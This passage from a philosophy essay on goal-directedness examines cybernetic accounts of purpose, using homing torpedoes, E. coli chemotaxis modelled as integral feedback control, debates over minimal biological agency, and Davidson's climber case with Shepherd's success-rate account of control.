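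Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with a hole in a ship, a destroyed torpedo and a partly drained battery. We call the hole the goal, but we may be drawing on what we already know about why navies fire torpedoes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, with some exasperation, that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the paper. They answered his point about human purposes by observing that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer never meant it to (reported in Tugby 2024, *The property of goal-directedness*). A torpedo that circled round and homed on the submarine that fired it would be an example, because it would correct its course towards a result nobody wanted.

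This shows that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's, but it leaves open how to choose among the several results of a torpedo's run. Nahas notes that the reply also widened the class of purposeful behaviour to include passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. If a compass needle has the goal of pointing north, it is hard to deny that a marble has the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl.

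The attack, the reply and a rejoinder by Taylor all appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In the rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account of purpose, and gave one based on desire and belief. On this account, a thing behaves purposefully when it desires some result and behaves in a way it believes will achieve it. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

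Taylor added that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since the American philosopher Perry had discussed virtually the same idea in 1917, with thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. But Perry's provisional definition of purpose, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, is closer to Taylor's view. Under that definition, an action has a purpose when it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects.

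Taylor's account is a version of what later became the standard theory of action, and it easily handles the clock and the compass. But it also means we can't say whether a torpedo has a purpose until we know whether it has beliefs and desires, and McCarthy and Searle could not agree on that even for a thermostat.

### What counts as feedback

Taylor restated the idea of feedback in his own terms without challenging it. He wrote that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, later remarked that the critics had attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively.

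Intuition does not take us very far here. Imagine a marble creeping down the side of a bowl of thick syrup, and a motorised cart that measures its distance from a chalk mark and drives towards the mark at a speed proportional to that distance. If x is the distance from the resting place and k is a constant, both may obey the same equation:

dx/dt = −kx

The cart and the marble each move back at a speed proportional to how far they have been displaced. Only the cart has a sensor, a signal and a motor, but we learn that by looking inside it, which a behavioristic study is not supposed to do. From outside, the slope of the bowl opposes the marble's displacement just as the motor opposes the cart's. If "controlled by negative feedback" is to include the cart and exclude the marble, it has to describe a mechanism as well as a pattern of behaviour.

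### Many routes to one end

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel also looked for a better description of the pattern. Their theories differ in detail, but Tugby finds that plasticity and persistence are central to all of them. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it adjusts to disturbances within a certain range to stay on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

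A homing torpedo can reach the same ship from many launching points, and if a current pushes it sideways, its rudder brings it back. These two abilities can be defined without mentioning goals or purposes, so they might explain goal-directedness in ordinary causal terms. On this account, goal-directedness depends only on the system as it is now, so a torpedo that came together by accident would still be goal-directed.

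The marble seems to pass as well. It rolls to the bottom of the bowl from any point on the rim, and if you nudge it, it rolls back. To exclude such cases, Sommerhoff and Nagel added the requirement that the variable that does the compensating must be independent of the variable that measures the disturbance, except for the link that the system itself provides. A torpedo's rudder could be at any angle whatever the direction of the ship, and if you cut the wire between the sensor and the rudder, the rudder's angle no longer depends on the ship's direction. The marble fails this requirement because its position in the bowl determines the force that pushes it back, without a separate connection that could be removed.

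This gives the right answer for both the marble and the syrup, but it does so by bringing in the mechanism, because in a torpedo that is working properly, the rudder depends on the direction of the ship as strictly as the force on the marble depends on the marble's position.

One could also reply that the marble's persistence is very limited. A small ridge stops it, whereas a falcon flies round a tree to reach its prey. The difference is real, but a simple torpedo would run straight into a rock. If goal-directedness depends on the range of this persistence, it comes in degrees, and the torpedo is nearer to the marble than to the falcon. Tugby accepts degrees, but they would not give us a boundary between controllers and agents unless we had some reason to draw it at a particular point.

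### When the target is missing

Israel Scheffler argued against theories that define goals by behaviour, using the example of a cat that crouches all afternoon in front of an empty mousehole. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that a goal can be attained only if some signals from it direct the behaviour at some time, but a mouse that isn't there sends no signals. Appealing to plasticity and persistence doesn't help if we attribute them to a system only after watching it succeed. And if success is unnecessary, we can no longer identify the goal from the behaviour, because crouching is as consistent with hoping for a bird as with hoping for a mouse.

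The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues describes a machine that is awkward for its own definition of purpose. The machine seeks light, but it overshoots whenever it turns, corrects too hard, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The paper compares it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their lips, and suggests that the cerebellum controls feedback in purposeful movement. But the machine never reaches the "final condition" that was supposed to define its goal, so we know what the goal is only because the paper tells us what the machine was for.

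The obvious repair is to say that catching a mouse is the cat's goal if the cat would have caught one had one appeared. Tugby goes through the difficulties with this. The owner might have come in with some salmon just then, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. We can rule that out by supposing that the cat's state of mind stays the same. But Scheffler had pointed out that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, had one appeared, even though it was not crouching for cream. Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" does not help much, because nobody can list every possible obstacle, and counting anything that prevents the outcome as an obstacle makes the statement trivially true.

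These problems are worse for the cat than for the torpedo. If someone fires a homing torpedo into an empty sea, we can say that it would have turned towards a ship if there had been one in range, and there are no competing targets like the cat's mice, birds and cream. The worst ambiguity is whether the torpedo's goal is the ship or the ship's noise. Navies have exploited this by towing noisemakers behind ships to draw torpedoes away. We say that a torpedo that hits a noisemaker has been fooled, but nothing in its behaviour favours "ships" over "things that sound like ships" as the description of its goal.

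Some philosophers, including Fred Adams, have concluded that a goal-directed system must contain an internal representation of its goal. On this view, the cat is after a mouse because of what some state of the cat represents, whether or not a mouse turns up. This is very close to Shepherd's content condition. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have such states, and explores an alternative on which goal-directedness is a real, irreducible power of the system. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and a torpedo could likewise have the power to home in on ships even if it never meets one.

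The appeal to powers also has problems, and Tugby admits two. If the standard for plasticity and persistence is low, nearly every power will count as goal-directed, including perhaps the marble's. Goals that nobody can achieve are also hard to explain in terms of powers. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. They had a goal, but it is odd to say they had a power to achieve it.

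Representation is therefore not the only way to solve Scheffler's problem, and which solution is enough depends on the case. For the torpedo, a power or a statement about what it would have done seems to be enough. The cat's case also requires a present state that makes it ready for mice and not for cream, though this state might only select among responses without representing anything. For the circle-squarers, it is hard to see what could fix the goal except a representation of it. So the problem supports the content condition for creatures that can pursue what does not exist, but leaves open whether simpler systems need to meet it.

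### Whose goal is it?

Hans Jonas raised a different objection in 1953. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism has to keep going in order to exist, so only the organism has a stake in how things turn out. Nahas finds much the same criticism in other continental philosophers of the period and calls it the problem of the missing agent. The problem is that a goal has to be somebody's goal, and somebody has to benefit when it is reached. A knife, for example, has a purpose only because people make and use knives. In this sense the torpedo's purpose is not intrinsic, even if steering towards the target is intrinsic to how it works.

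Jonas's objection adds another sense in which a goal can belong to a system. Shepherd's ownership condition distinguishes the agent from its sub-systems, while Jonas distinguishes the system from the people who built it and use it. A torpedo might pass Shepherd's test, because the whole torpedo pursues the ship, and still fail Jonas's, because it is the navy that wants the ship sunk.

In 1952 the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby described an organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive, and compared its internal regulation to keeping the readings on a ship's dials within limits. Nahas objects that the dials have nothing to do with the ship's continued existence, but a ship whose boiler pressure goes far enough past the limit may be destroyed. Still, it is the crew who care about the readings, and they could abandon the ship.

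The cyberneticist would do better to admit that the torpedo has nothing at stake but deny that having a goal requires having something at stake. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but its sting is still directed at the mammal. Jonas could reply that the bee is at least the kind of thing that has needs. The cyberneticist might then try to explain those needs in the same way as the sting. Yin, for instance, treats organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. If that is right, an organism's concern might consist of more loops of the same kind, with some setting the targets for others.

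It would still matter what the loops do. Unlike a torpedo, which you can store for ten years, recharge and fire, a bee cannot be switched off and started again. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors, meaning states towards which a system's activity tends for a while. A cyberneticist could accept that description. But they take the standard for success and failure from the self-maintenance of the whole organism, and a torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds.

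## The bacterium that swims towards food

Unlike a homing torpedo, *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, needs food to survive. It swims towards food using a mechanism that biologists understand in unusual detail. If being alive turns a controller into an agent, *E. coli* should be one of the simplest agents.

### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims with several thin filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing a new and largely random direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble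 about a tenth of a second.

As Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, the cell is too small to detect a reliable difference in concentration between its two ends before random jostling turns it round, so it cannot steer directly towards food. Instead, it gets there using a short memory, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. If the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises during a run, the run tends to last longer. Otherwise the cell tumbles sooner.

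A small bias in run length is enough to carry the cell up the gradient. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, half its runs go up the gradient and half go down, and upward runs last 1.3 seconds on average while downward runs last 1.0 seconds. One run of each kind, with a tumble after each, takes 2.5 seconds and leaves the cell 6 micrometres further up. The cell therefore climbs at about an eighth of its swimming speed, even though the direction of each run is random.

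The cell also navigates with very little information. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured signalling in single cells and found that it encodes about a hundredth of the useful information that physics allows. In simulations that Endres describes, an ideal cell that used all the information available at its surface climbed the gradient only a few times faster. Adlam and colleagues would not count *E. coli* as an agent, because they reserve the word for systems that reliably take the best available action, but the accounts that do count it have much weaker criteria.

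### How the receptors reset

*Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) traces the path from the receptors to the motors. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate group can bind to a motor and make a tumble more likely. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY with a phosphate group reaches the motors and the run continues.

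With this path alone, CheA would stay almost inactive in water full of attractant, the cell would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise in concentration would make little difference. Two slower enzymes, CheR and CheB, prevent this. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active. CheB removes methyl groups, and it works faster when CheA is active.

In a simplified version of a model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, CheR works at a constant rate and CheB at a rate proportional to the receptors' activity. If m is the level of methylation, A is the activity, and k_R and k_B are constants, then

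dm/dt = k_R − k_B × A

Methylation stops changing only when A = k_R / k_B. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this equation, so the activity returns to the same value at any background concentration. The exact form of the equation matters little. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that it is enough for methylation to slow down and demethylation to speed up as activity rises, because the two rates can then be equal at only one level of activity.

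As an example with invented numbers, let k_R be 0.03 and k_B be 0.1 per second, so that the resting activity is 0.3. Let the activity be simply m − s, where s is the effect of the attractant, and suppose a sudden rise in concentration increases s from 1.0 to 1.2.

| Time | Effect of attractant (s) | Methylation (m) | Activity (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Just after it | 1.2 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
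| 10 seconds later | 1.2 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| 30 seconds later | 1.2 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| Much later | 1.2 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

While the activity is low, the cell tumbles less and keeps swimming in the direction that brought it to the higher concentration. Once methylation has adjusted to the new concentration, the cell tumbles as often as before and can respond to the next change.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised this as integral control, the method that brings the thermostat's room to exactly 20°C. The equation can be rewritten as

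dm/dt = k_B × (k_R / k_B − A)

The bracket is the gap between the resting activity and the present activity, so the methylation level acts as a running total of the error. This makes the cell's adaptation robust. Doubling the amount of CheR in the example would move the resting activity to 0.6, but the activity would still return exactly to that value after any disturbance. Experiments by Uri Alon and colleagues found that adaptation stays precise through large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved, and Yi and colleagues argue that this robustness requires some form of integral control.

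Perfect adaptation requires the methylation rate to depend only on activity, but *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* reports a strain with only one type of receptor in which the rate also falls sharply as methylation rises.

### What the loop controls and what the swimming achieves

The feedback loop regulates receptor activity, not the food supply. *Nonadaptive Fluctuation in an Adaptive Sensory System* points out that a sensor that adapts in this way carries no information about the background concentration. A bacterium that has spent some time in a rich broth has the same receptor activity as one in a thin broth, so it tumbles just as often and is no closer to its set point.

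If we identify the goal-state from the controller's equation, as we could with the integral thermostat, the goal-state of this loop is a certain level of receptor activity. Swimming up a gradient keeps pushing the activity away from that level, and the cell can climb only because the loop corrects the error slowly. If methylation kept up with every change in concentration, the activity would never leave its set point, and runs up the gradient would be no longer than runs down it. The delay, which would be a defect in a thermostat, serves as the bacterium's memory. Methylation reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, binding reflects the concentration now, and the activity depends on the difference between them.

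The loop also doesn't check whether the cell has eaten anything. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest, much as a torpedo follows a noisemaker towed as a decoy.

It is therefore hard to find anything in the cell that meets Shepherd's content condition. The set point is a ratio of two reaction rates, and no part of the cell holds it the way a thermostat's dial holds its setting. Methylation is a better candidate for a representation, but it would represent how things were a few seconds ago rather than how they should be.

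Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, call it debatable whether a bacterium moving along a gradient represents its environment. Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) gives a reason to doubt it. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, Burge distinguishes representing the environment from merely registering information about it. We can describe the sensory state of a very simple organism as accurate or mistaken, but the description doesn't help explain what happens. Burge thinks that perception proper involves constancies, such as seeing a plate as round when it is tilted and casts an oval image on the eye. A constancy tracks one property of the world through changing stimulation. The bacterium's adaptation instead discards the difference between one concentration and another, though it may look like a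 constancy because the activity settles at the same value in different conditions.

Dretske and Ruth Millikan would be more willing to say that *E. coli* represents its surroundings, because they explain error in terms of biological function. A receptor that has the function of detecting food makes a mistake when it responds to something useless. Burge replies that misrepresentation and biological failure can occur separately. An animal whose predator detector goes off too often misrepresents its surroundings, but it may benefit if the extra running makes it stronger and more agile. This dispute is about whether *E. coli* represents its surroundings at all. Even if it does, it may not represent food as something to be reached.

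### Minimal agency and goals of one's own

If *E. coli* is an agent but doesn't represent a goal, something else must make it an agent. Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three requirements for minimal agency: individuality, asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the agent is a unified thing distinguishable from its surroundings. *E. coli* builds its own membrane and enzymes out of what it takes in, and the membrane holds together the enzymes that build it. A torpedo also has a casing, but a factory made it. Asymmetry means that the agent regulates its interaction with its surroundings and isn't only affected by them. A current can carry a dead cell somewhere better, but a living cell that lengthens its run helps cause the change. A torpedo also meets this requirement. Normativity means that this activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the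 agent. For *E. coli*, running out of sugar is a failure because the processes that make up the cell would stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an "intrinsic goal to be".

This leads easily to the claim, close to Jonas's, that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, because nothing can matter to a system unless its existence depends on what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues accordingly concluded that artificial systems lack even minimal agency. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) say they think machines are unlikely ever to develop it, and that the agency machines appear to have belongs to the people who made them. Their view would also apply to language models.

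Bourrat and Barron defend a weaker claim. Their test is a thought experiment in which we move something from its place to a random spot elsewhere in its normal environment and see whether it can keep itself going and reproduce. A bacterium can, and so can a whole colony of honeybees. A heart cannot unless a surgeon reconnects it, so any goal it seems to have belongs to the animal. Passing the test makes a thing only a candidate for having goals. They admit that the choice of "normal environment" is partly arbitrary, and the results can be odd. For example, some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, pass the test inside a cell, while the heart fails.

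An account that bases agency on self-maintenance may explain how an organism survives without explaining what makes some of its behaviour action. Sweating, for example, seems to meet all three requirements: a person is a self-maintaining individual, sweating changes how her body exchanges heat with the air, and it helps to keep her alive. Yet sweating is not something she does in the way that opening a window is. Defenders of minimal agency could accept that sweating is an exercise of it, but then the notion would no longer capture the difference between doing something and having it happen, which was the reason for wanting a theory of agency.

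In *E. coli*, the norm is also only loosely connected to the steering. The cell's survival depends on its metabolism, but the pathway from the receptors to the motors responds to whatever binds to them. A starving cell will climb a gradient of an attractant it cannot use. The pathway exists because it usually led the cell's ancestors to food, but this explains the norm by past natural selection and not by the cell's present efforts to maintain itself.

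Some animals act against their own survival. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, give the example of *Antechinus*, a small marsupial. The males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. If an animal's only intrinsic goal is to continue existing, mating this way works against that goal, yet it looks as goal-directed as anything an animal does. We can count reproduction as another intrinsic goal, but again the reason for doing so seems to come from evolution.

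Moss (2024), who introduces a set of papers on the subject in *Concepts of Agency*, asks in another article whether this approach hides tensions or contradictions. It seems at least to combine two ideas that need separate defences, the plausible idea that living things have needs and the implausible idea that whatever they do to meet those needs is action.

### Whole organisms and what their surroundings offer

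Burge excludes sweating differently. Primitive agency, as he calls it, requires "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from the organism's central behavioural capacities and not purely from its sub-systems. It does not require representation. Glands and the nerves that control them produce sweating, whereas the whole bacterium moves during a run.

Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, argues that this account is trivial because no empirical evidence could refute it. It is hard to say what "central behavioural capacities" are. Pollon considers whether they belong to a particular part of the organism, such as a cell's nucleus or an animal's central nervous system, but *E. coli* has neither. Its receptors and the CheA attached to them could count as its central capacities, since they influence all its motors, or as a sub-system, since they are a few kinds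 of protein among thousands. No measurement would show which description is right. "Trivial" may be too harsh, because a definition can be useful even if no experiment could refute it. But a definition does have to sort cases, and Burge's does not clearly classify *E. coli*.

Pollon suggests looking instead for organisms that move towards the best place overall when several features of their surroundings matter to them and may conflict. Biologists can test for this, and *E. coli* would probably pass. In 1974 Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed it to attractants and repellents together and found that it responded to whichever was present at the more effective concentration. It is less clear whether this amounts to agency, since an engineer could build a torpedo that adds together the signals from two sensors.

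Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that bacteria are agents but not cognitive agents. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, which are what the surroundings offer an organism, and holds that this capacity comes in degrees. Bacteria are not cognitive agents because they cannot respond to rational norms in the open-ended way that we can. Fulda thinks bacteria seem puzzling because we assume that agency requires cognition, which would force us to either treat them as mere automata or credit them with full-blown thought, and he rejects both options.

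Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, sets out a similar view in more detail. An agent has goals, which it reaches reliably and by various routes, and a repertoire of things it can do. Affordances are what its surroundings offer, given its goals and repertoire. For *E. coli*, a rising concentration is an opportunity to reach richer water, and the cell exploits it by tumbling less. Cognition begins when a system can take the world to be a certain way whether or not it is. On this view the bacterium is an agent but not cognitive, whereas under Shepherd's content condition it would be neither.

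The definition of an affordance depends on the agent's goals. The definition of a goal is close to those of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel, which a homing torpedo satisfies. The torpedo also has a range of rudder angles and a noise to follow. Fulda says bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines, but the adaptation in chemotaxis is integral control, which engineers routinely build into machines.

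His case is stronger if we consider everything *E. coli* does. For example, when glucose is scarce and lactose is available, the cell switches on the genes it needs to digest lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that this is multistability, the ability of a system to settle into more than one stable pattern, and that nonliving systems have it too. A thin layer of liquid heated from below forms rolling currents and can switch between patterns as conditions change. They argue that if a wide repertoire makes the bacterium an agent, it is hard to see why the liquid is not one too.

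The obvious answer is that digesting lactose helps the cell, while no pattern is better or worse for the liquid. That may be right, but it again raises the question of what makes something better or worse. It could be the cell's present need to maintain itself, or the selection of its ancestors. These views have different implications for a bacterium that formed by chance five minutes ago, which would need sugar as much as any other bacterium but would have no evolutionary history. This example favours the first view, as the five-minute man did when the question was whether reasons require a history of learning. A biologist could fairly answer that no one has ever found such a bacterium.

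### Does biology need the concept?

Biologists can mean different things when they call an organism an agent. Moss reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha begins his analysis with two extremes. On the minimal concept, an agent is anything whose activity is driven from within. On the maximal concept, the activity must express a prior mental intention. Intermediate concepts require some norm by which the activity can go well or badly, but no intention. *E. coli* clearly meets the minimal concept, as a torpedo does, and almost certainly fails the maximal one. The serious disagreement is over whether it meets the intermediate ones.

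DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness and deny that there is anything useful between them. One is adaptation, which bacteria have and natural selection explains. The other is cognitive, and only some animals with complex nervous systems have it. They argue that, beyond these two kinds, yeast, ferns and mammals share no phenomenon for "agency" to name. DiFrisco held to this view in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2026), calling agency a psychological concept traditionally used to talk about human behaviour.

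They argue that a goal can explain something only if it is linked to something we can detect other than the outcome itself. Otherwise, if a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, we could say either that it missed its goal or that dying was its goal. Animals tend reliably towards death from many starting points, but nobody thinks that death is their goal. Okasha himself wrote that a process's goal, if it has one, is "heavily underdetermined by the process's actual behaviour". In chemotaxis, for example, the same swimming is consistent with the goal of reaching food, reaching aspartate or restoring the activity of the receptors.

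They also object to treating the whole organism as a cause. Experimenters can delete the gene for CheR and see how the swimming changes. But they cannot alter the whole bacterium while leaving its parts unchanged, so they cannot test whether the whole, rather than its parts, controls the swimming. The critics also see no gain in calling bacteria agents to a lesser degree, as Fulda does. Birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing about flight.

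They mainly criticize the claim that agency explains what neither mechanisms nor natural selection can. Minimal agency does not depend on that claim. Their only criticism of self-maintenance accounts in general is that biologists can explain the same features of cells without using the word "agency".

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that some advocates of agency have overreached, and that biologists have no evidence that all organisms make choices based on desires. But he accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He says agency is a phenomenon to be explained, not a rival explanation, just as photosynthesis is a real process even though it consists of molecular reactions. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict which way a particular hare will turn. Ball also argues that organisms' goals are real even though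 they came from evolution, writing that "evolution introduces goals".

Ball's other main example is a "phage" pursuing a bacterium. If he means the viruses usually called phages, the example is poor, because they cannot swim and only reach bacteria by drifting. A white blood cell crawling after a bacterium would be a better example. The general point holds up, but it shows less than Ball needs. We know photosynthesis is one phenomenon because we can specify its reactions, whereas with agency, people disagree about whether the hare, the white blood cell and the bacterium have anything in common beyond feedback and a history of selection.

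In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) respond to the objection that the concept has no research programme. They argue that we should judge talk of goals by whether it is testable and leads to new discoveries, not by whether it conflicts with philosophical ideas about which words apply to which things. Bourrat and Barron are more cautious, and think that describing a system as if it had a goal can save time and suggest hypotheses but can also mislead. For example, biologists once believed that worker bees exist to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the workers control her.

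Chemotaxis gives some support to both sides. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires any scientific account of agency to show that agency is indispensable to explanation. Yi and colleagues used control theory to explain how the receptors reset, and their explanation doesn't require the cell to be an agent. But Mattingly and colleagues wanted to measure how much "behaviorally-relevant information" the cell encodes, and information is relevant in that sense only if it helps the cell climb a chemical gradient. They had to assume that the purpose of swimming is to climb the gradient before they could ask how well the cell does it. An engineer testing a thermostat makes the same kind of assumption about the thermostat's purpose.

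## The climber who lets go by accident

*E. coli* reaches food although probably nothing inside it represents food as a goal. In a nearly opposite case, a person has a goal, and having it helps to bring about the result he has in mind, yet he doesn't do anything.

Donald Davidson described the best-known case in 1973, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and want "so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his hold", but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

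Davidson's climber has only a want and a belief. Later writers often give him an intention to let go, which makes the case harder for a theory to handle, because its defenders can no longer reply that he had not made up his mind. That version better tests Shepherd's causal condition, since an intention is the clearest example of a plan-state.

### Two ways for the causation to go astray

Philosophers call the climber's case basic deviance, because the causal chain goes wrong between the mental state and the bodily movement. In consequential deviance, the agent does act, and the chain goes wrong later. In Davidson's example, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, and the shot led to the death he wanted, but he did not kill his victim intentionally.

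Mele and Moser require the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. This rules out the case of the pigs, which were not part of the plan, but it doesn't rule out the climber's. A plan to let go of a rope may contain nothing but letting go, and the rope does leave his hand. Letting go is normally a basic action, one that a person can perform without doing something else as a means to it, so there are no intermediate steps to compare with the plan.

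The standard theory of action says that the right mental states must cause the movement in the right way. It has to describe the right way without appealing to intentional action, since that is what the theory is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that the description also can't rely on an unexplained notion of control. Shepherd faces the same danger, because defining the exercise of control as producing behaviour that matches a plan non-deviantly is circular if "non-deviantly" means "in a controlled way".

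Davidson doubted that anyone could escape this circle. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he also thought that nobody needed to. Alvin Goldman left it to science to find out how mental states cause movements in ordinary action. But we could not tell from a description of the usual human mechanism which departures from it matter. For example, someone who moved her arm through an artificial nerve would still be moving it.

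Other philosophers have looked for something the climber's fright lacks. Harry Frankfurt argued that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening, not merely set it off. Others require the movement to be sensitive to information about what needs doing. The climber's hand would have opened the same way if the rope had been stickier, and it would still have opened if he had noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. Both proposals require something close to negative feedback, and both have trouble with very quick movements. A snake's strike is over before feedback could correct it, but that is a poor reason to class it with the climber's slip.

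### Control as a success rate

Shepherd's solution starts with the example of Frankie, a batter who has never hit a home run. When his coach puts a ball on a tee, Frankie hits the tee more often than the ball. After seeing a film about believing in oneself, he shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and hits one. His intention caused the swing, and the result matched the intention perfectly. But if we suspect that he had no control over where the ball went, we naturally ask whether he could do it again.

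Suppose the pitch comes in one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles are slightly more tired. We can keep his intention the same, vary these conditions many times and count the home runs. For Shepherd, the success rate is the degree of control Frankie possesses. More exactly, an agent possesses control to degree r, with respect to some level of match with a plan, if the agent reaches that level in a proportion r of a well-selected set of circumstances, and the plan helps cause the behaviour in every one of them.

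In Shepherd's example, Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within one inch 46 times and comes within five inches 82 times, so his degree of control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on which result counts as success. We could get more figures by testing him when he is tired or in another pub. Shepherd compares control to a histogram with many dimensions, and doesn't think any one of these numbers is Bill's real degree of control.

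A set of circumstances is well selected if it is large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the rate, and if it is clear what stays fixed and what varies. A hundred real throws would be rather few, because the score of a player whose long-run rate was 11% would usually vary by chance between 5 and 17 bullseyes.

When we assess control, the circumstances we hold fixed can matter more than the number of cases we consider. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd describes a basketball player called Nic, who makes 91% of his free throws but has recently been missing the ones that would win a game. Nic has excellent control across all his free throws, but he may have very little across those he takes with no time left and his team a point behind. These assessments are compatible, and a coach would want to know both.

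### Three clauses for a single occasion

Even an agent with plenty of control can succeed by luck, as when a good golfer's ball bounces off a tree and lands in the middle of the fairway. To get from success rates to what happened on one occasion, Shepherd therefore selects the circumstances more strictly. He starts from the actual occasion, includes everything about the agent and the surroundings that makes a difference, and then considers how things might have varied. Suppose a man is both anxious and well rested. He usually does badly when he is this anxious and well when he is this rested, so the set of circumstances must include both facts. Shepherd calls such a set comprehensive.

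The definition of non-deviant causation then has three clauses, to which it helps to give names:

1. The range clause: the agent's behaviour matches the plan to a degree that is within a sufficiently normal range for that agent across the comprehensive set.
2. The route clause: the causal pathways that produced the behaviour lead to that degree of match sufficiently often, when the agent's behaviour takes them, across the set.
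3. The influence clause: the plan-state is among the causes of the behaviour.

Frankie satisfies the influence clause, because he swung as he did partly because of his intention. But a home run is far outside his normal range, and blind swings hardly ever produce one, so he fails the other two clauses. He may still have had some control over the swing itself, since he could presumably swing hard with his eyes shut whenever he liked.

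The climber's case is closer. His intention caused the fright that loosened his grip, which satisfies the influence clause. He probably satisfies the range clause as well, because people who mean to let go of a rope nearly always manage it. The result therefore depends on the route clause. In the 2013 paper, Shepherd says behaviour produced by such pathways does not generally succeed. Fright may loosen a man's grip, but it could equally make him clench his fist or freeze. If the climber's fright would open his hand only occasionally, he fails the route clause, and the definition gives the right result.

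In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*, Frost, Paul and Shepherd (2021) debated whether the definition excludes the climber. Sarah Paul pointed out that dropping a rope can be so easy that a single tremor is enough. If almost anything the climber did would make him let go, fright would also be a reliable route to letting go. Shepherd accepts this consequence in his book for a stranger case, in which an angel balanced on the head of a pin moves completely at random and intends to fall. Whatever the angel does will make it fall, and Shepherd counts the fall as non-deviant.

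Paul rejected this because, however easy success is, the movement might come either from the plan's content or from its unnerving effect on the agent. Shepherd replied that the usual stories are not cases of easy success, because we compare the jittery release with a more controlled one that the climber may have had in mind. In a truly easy case, he argued, the plan leaves open how the agent moves. If the agent would behave the same way under either explanation, whatever small changes we made to the circumstances, he saw no difference between the two.

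That reply overlooks a climber who always takes fright when he intends to let go of something, and whose hand always opens when he takes fright. He satisfies all three clauses. But if he had intended to let go on the count of three, or to let the rope out slowly, his hand would still have opened at once. A climber in control would have waited, or let the rope out little by little. Shepherd's test cannot detect this difference because it keeps the plan the same throughout.

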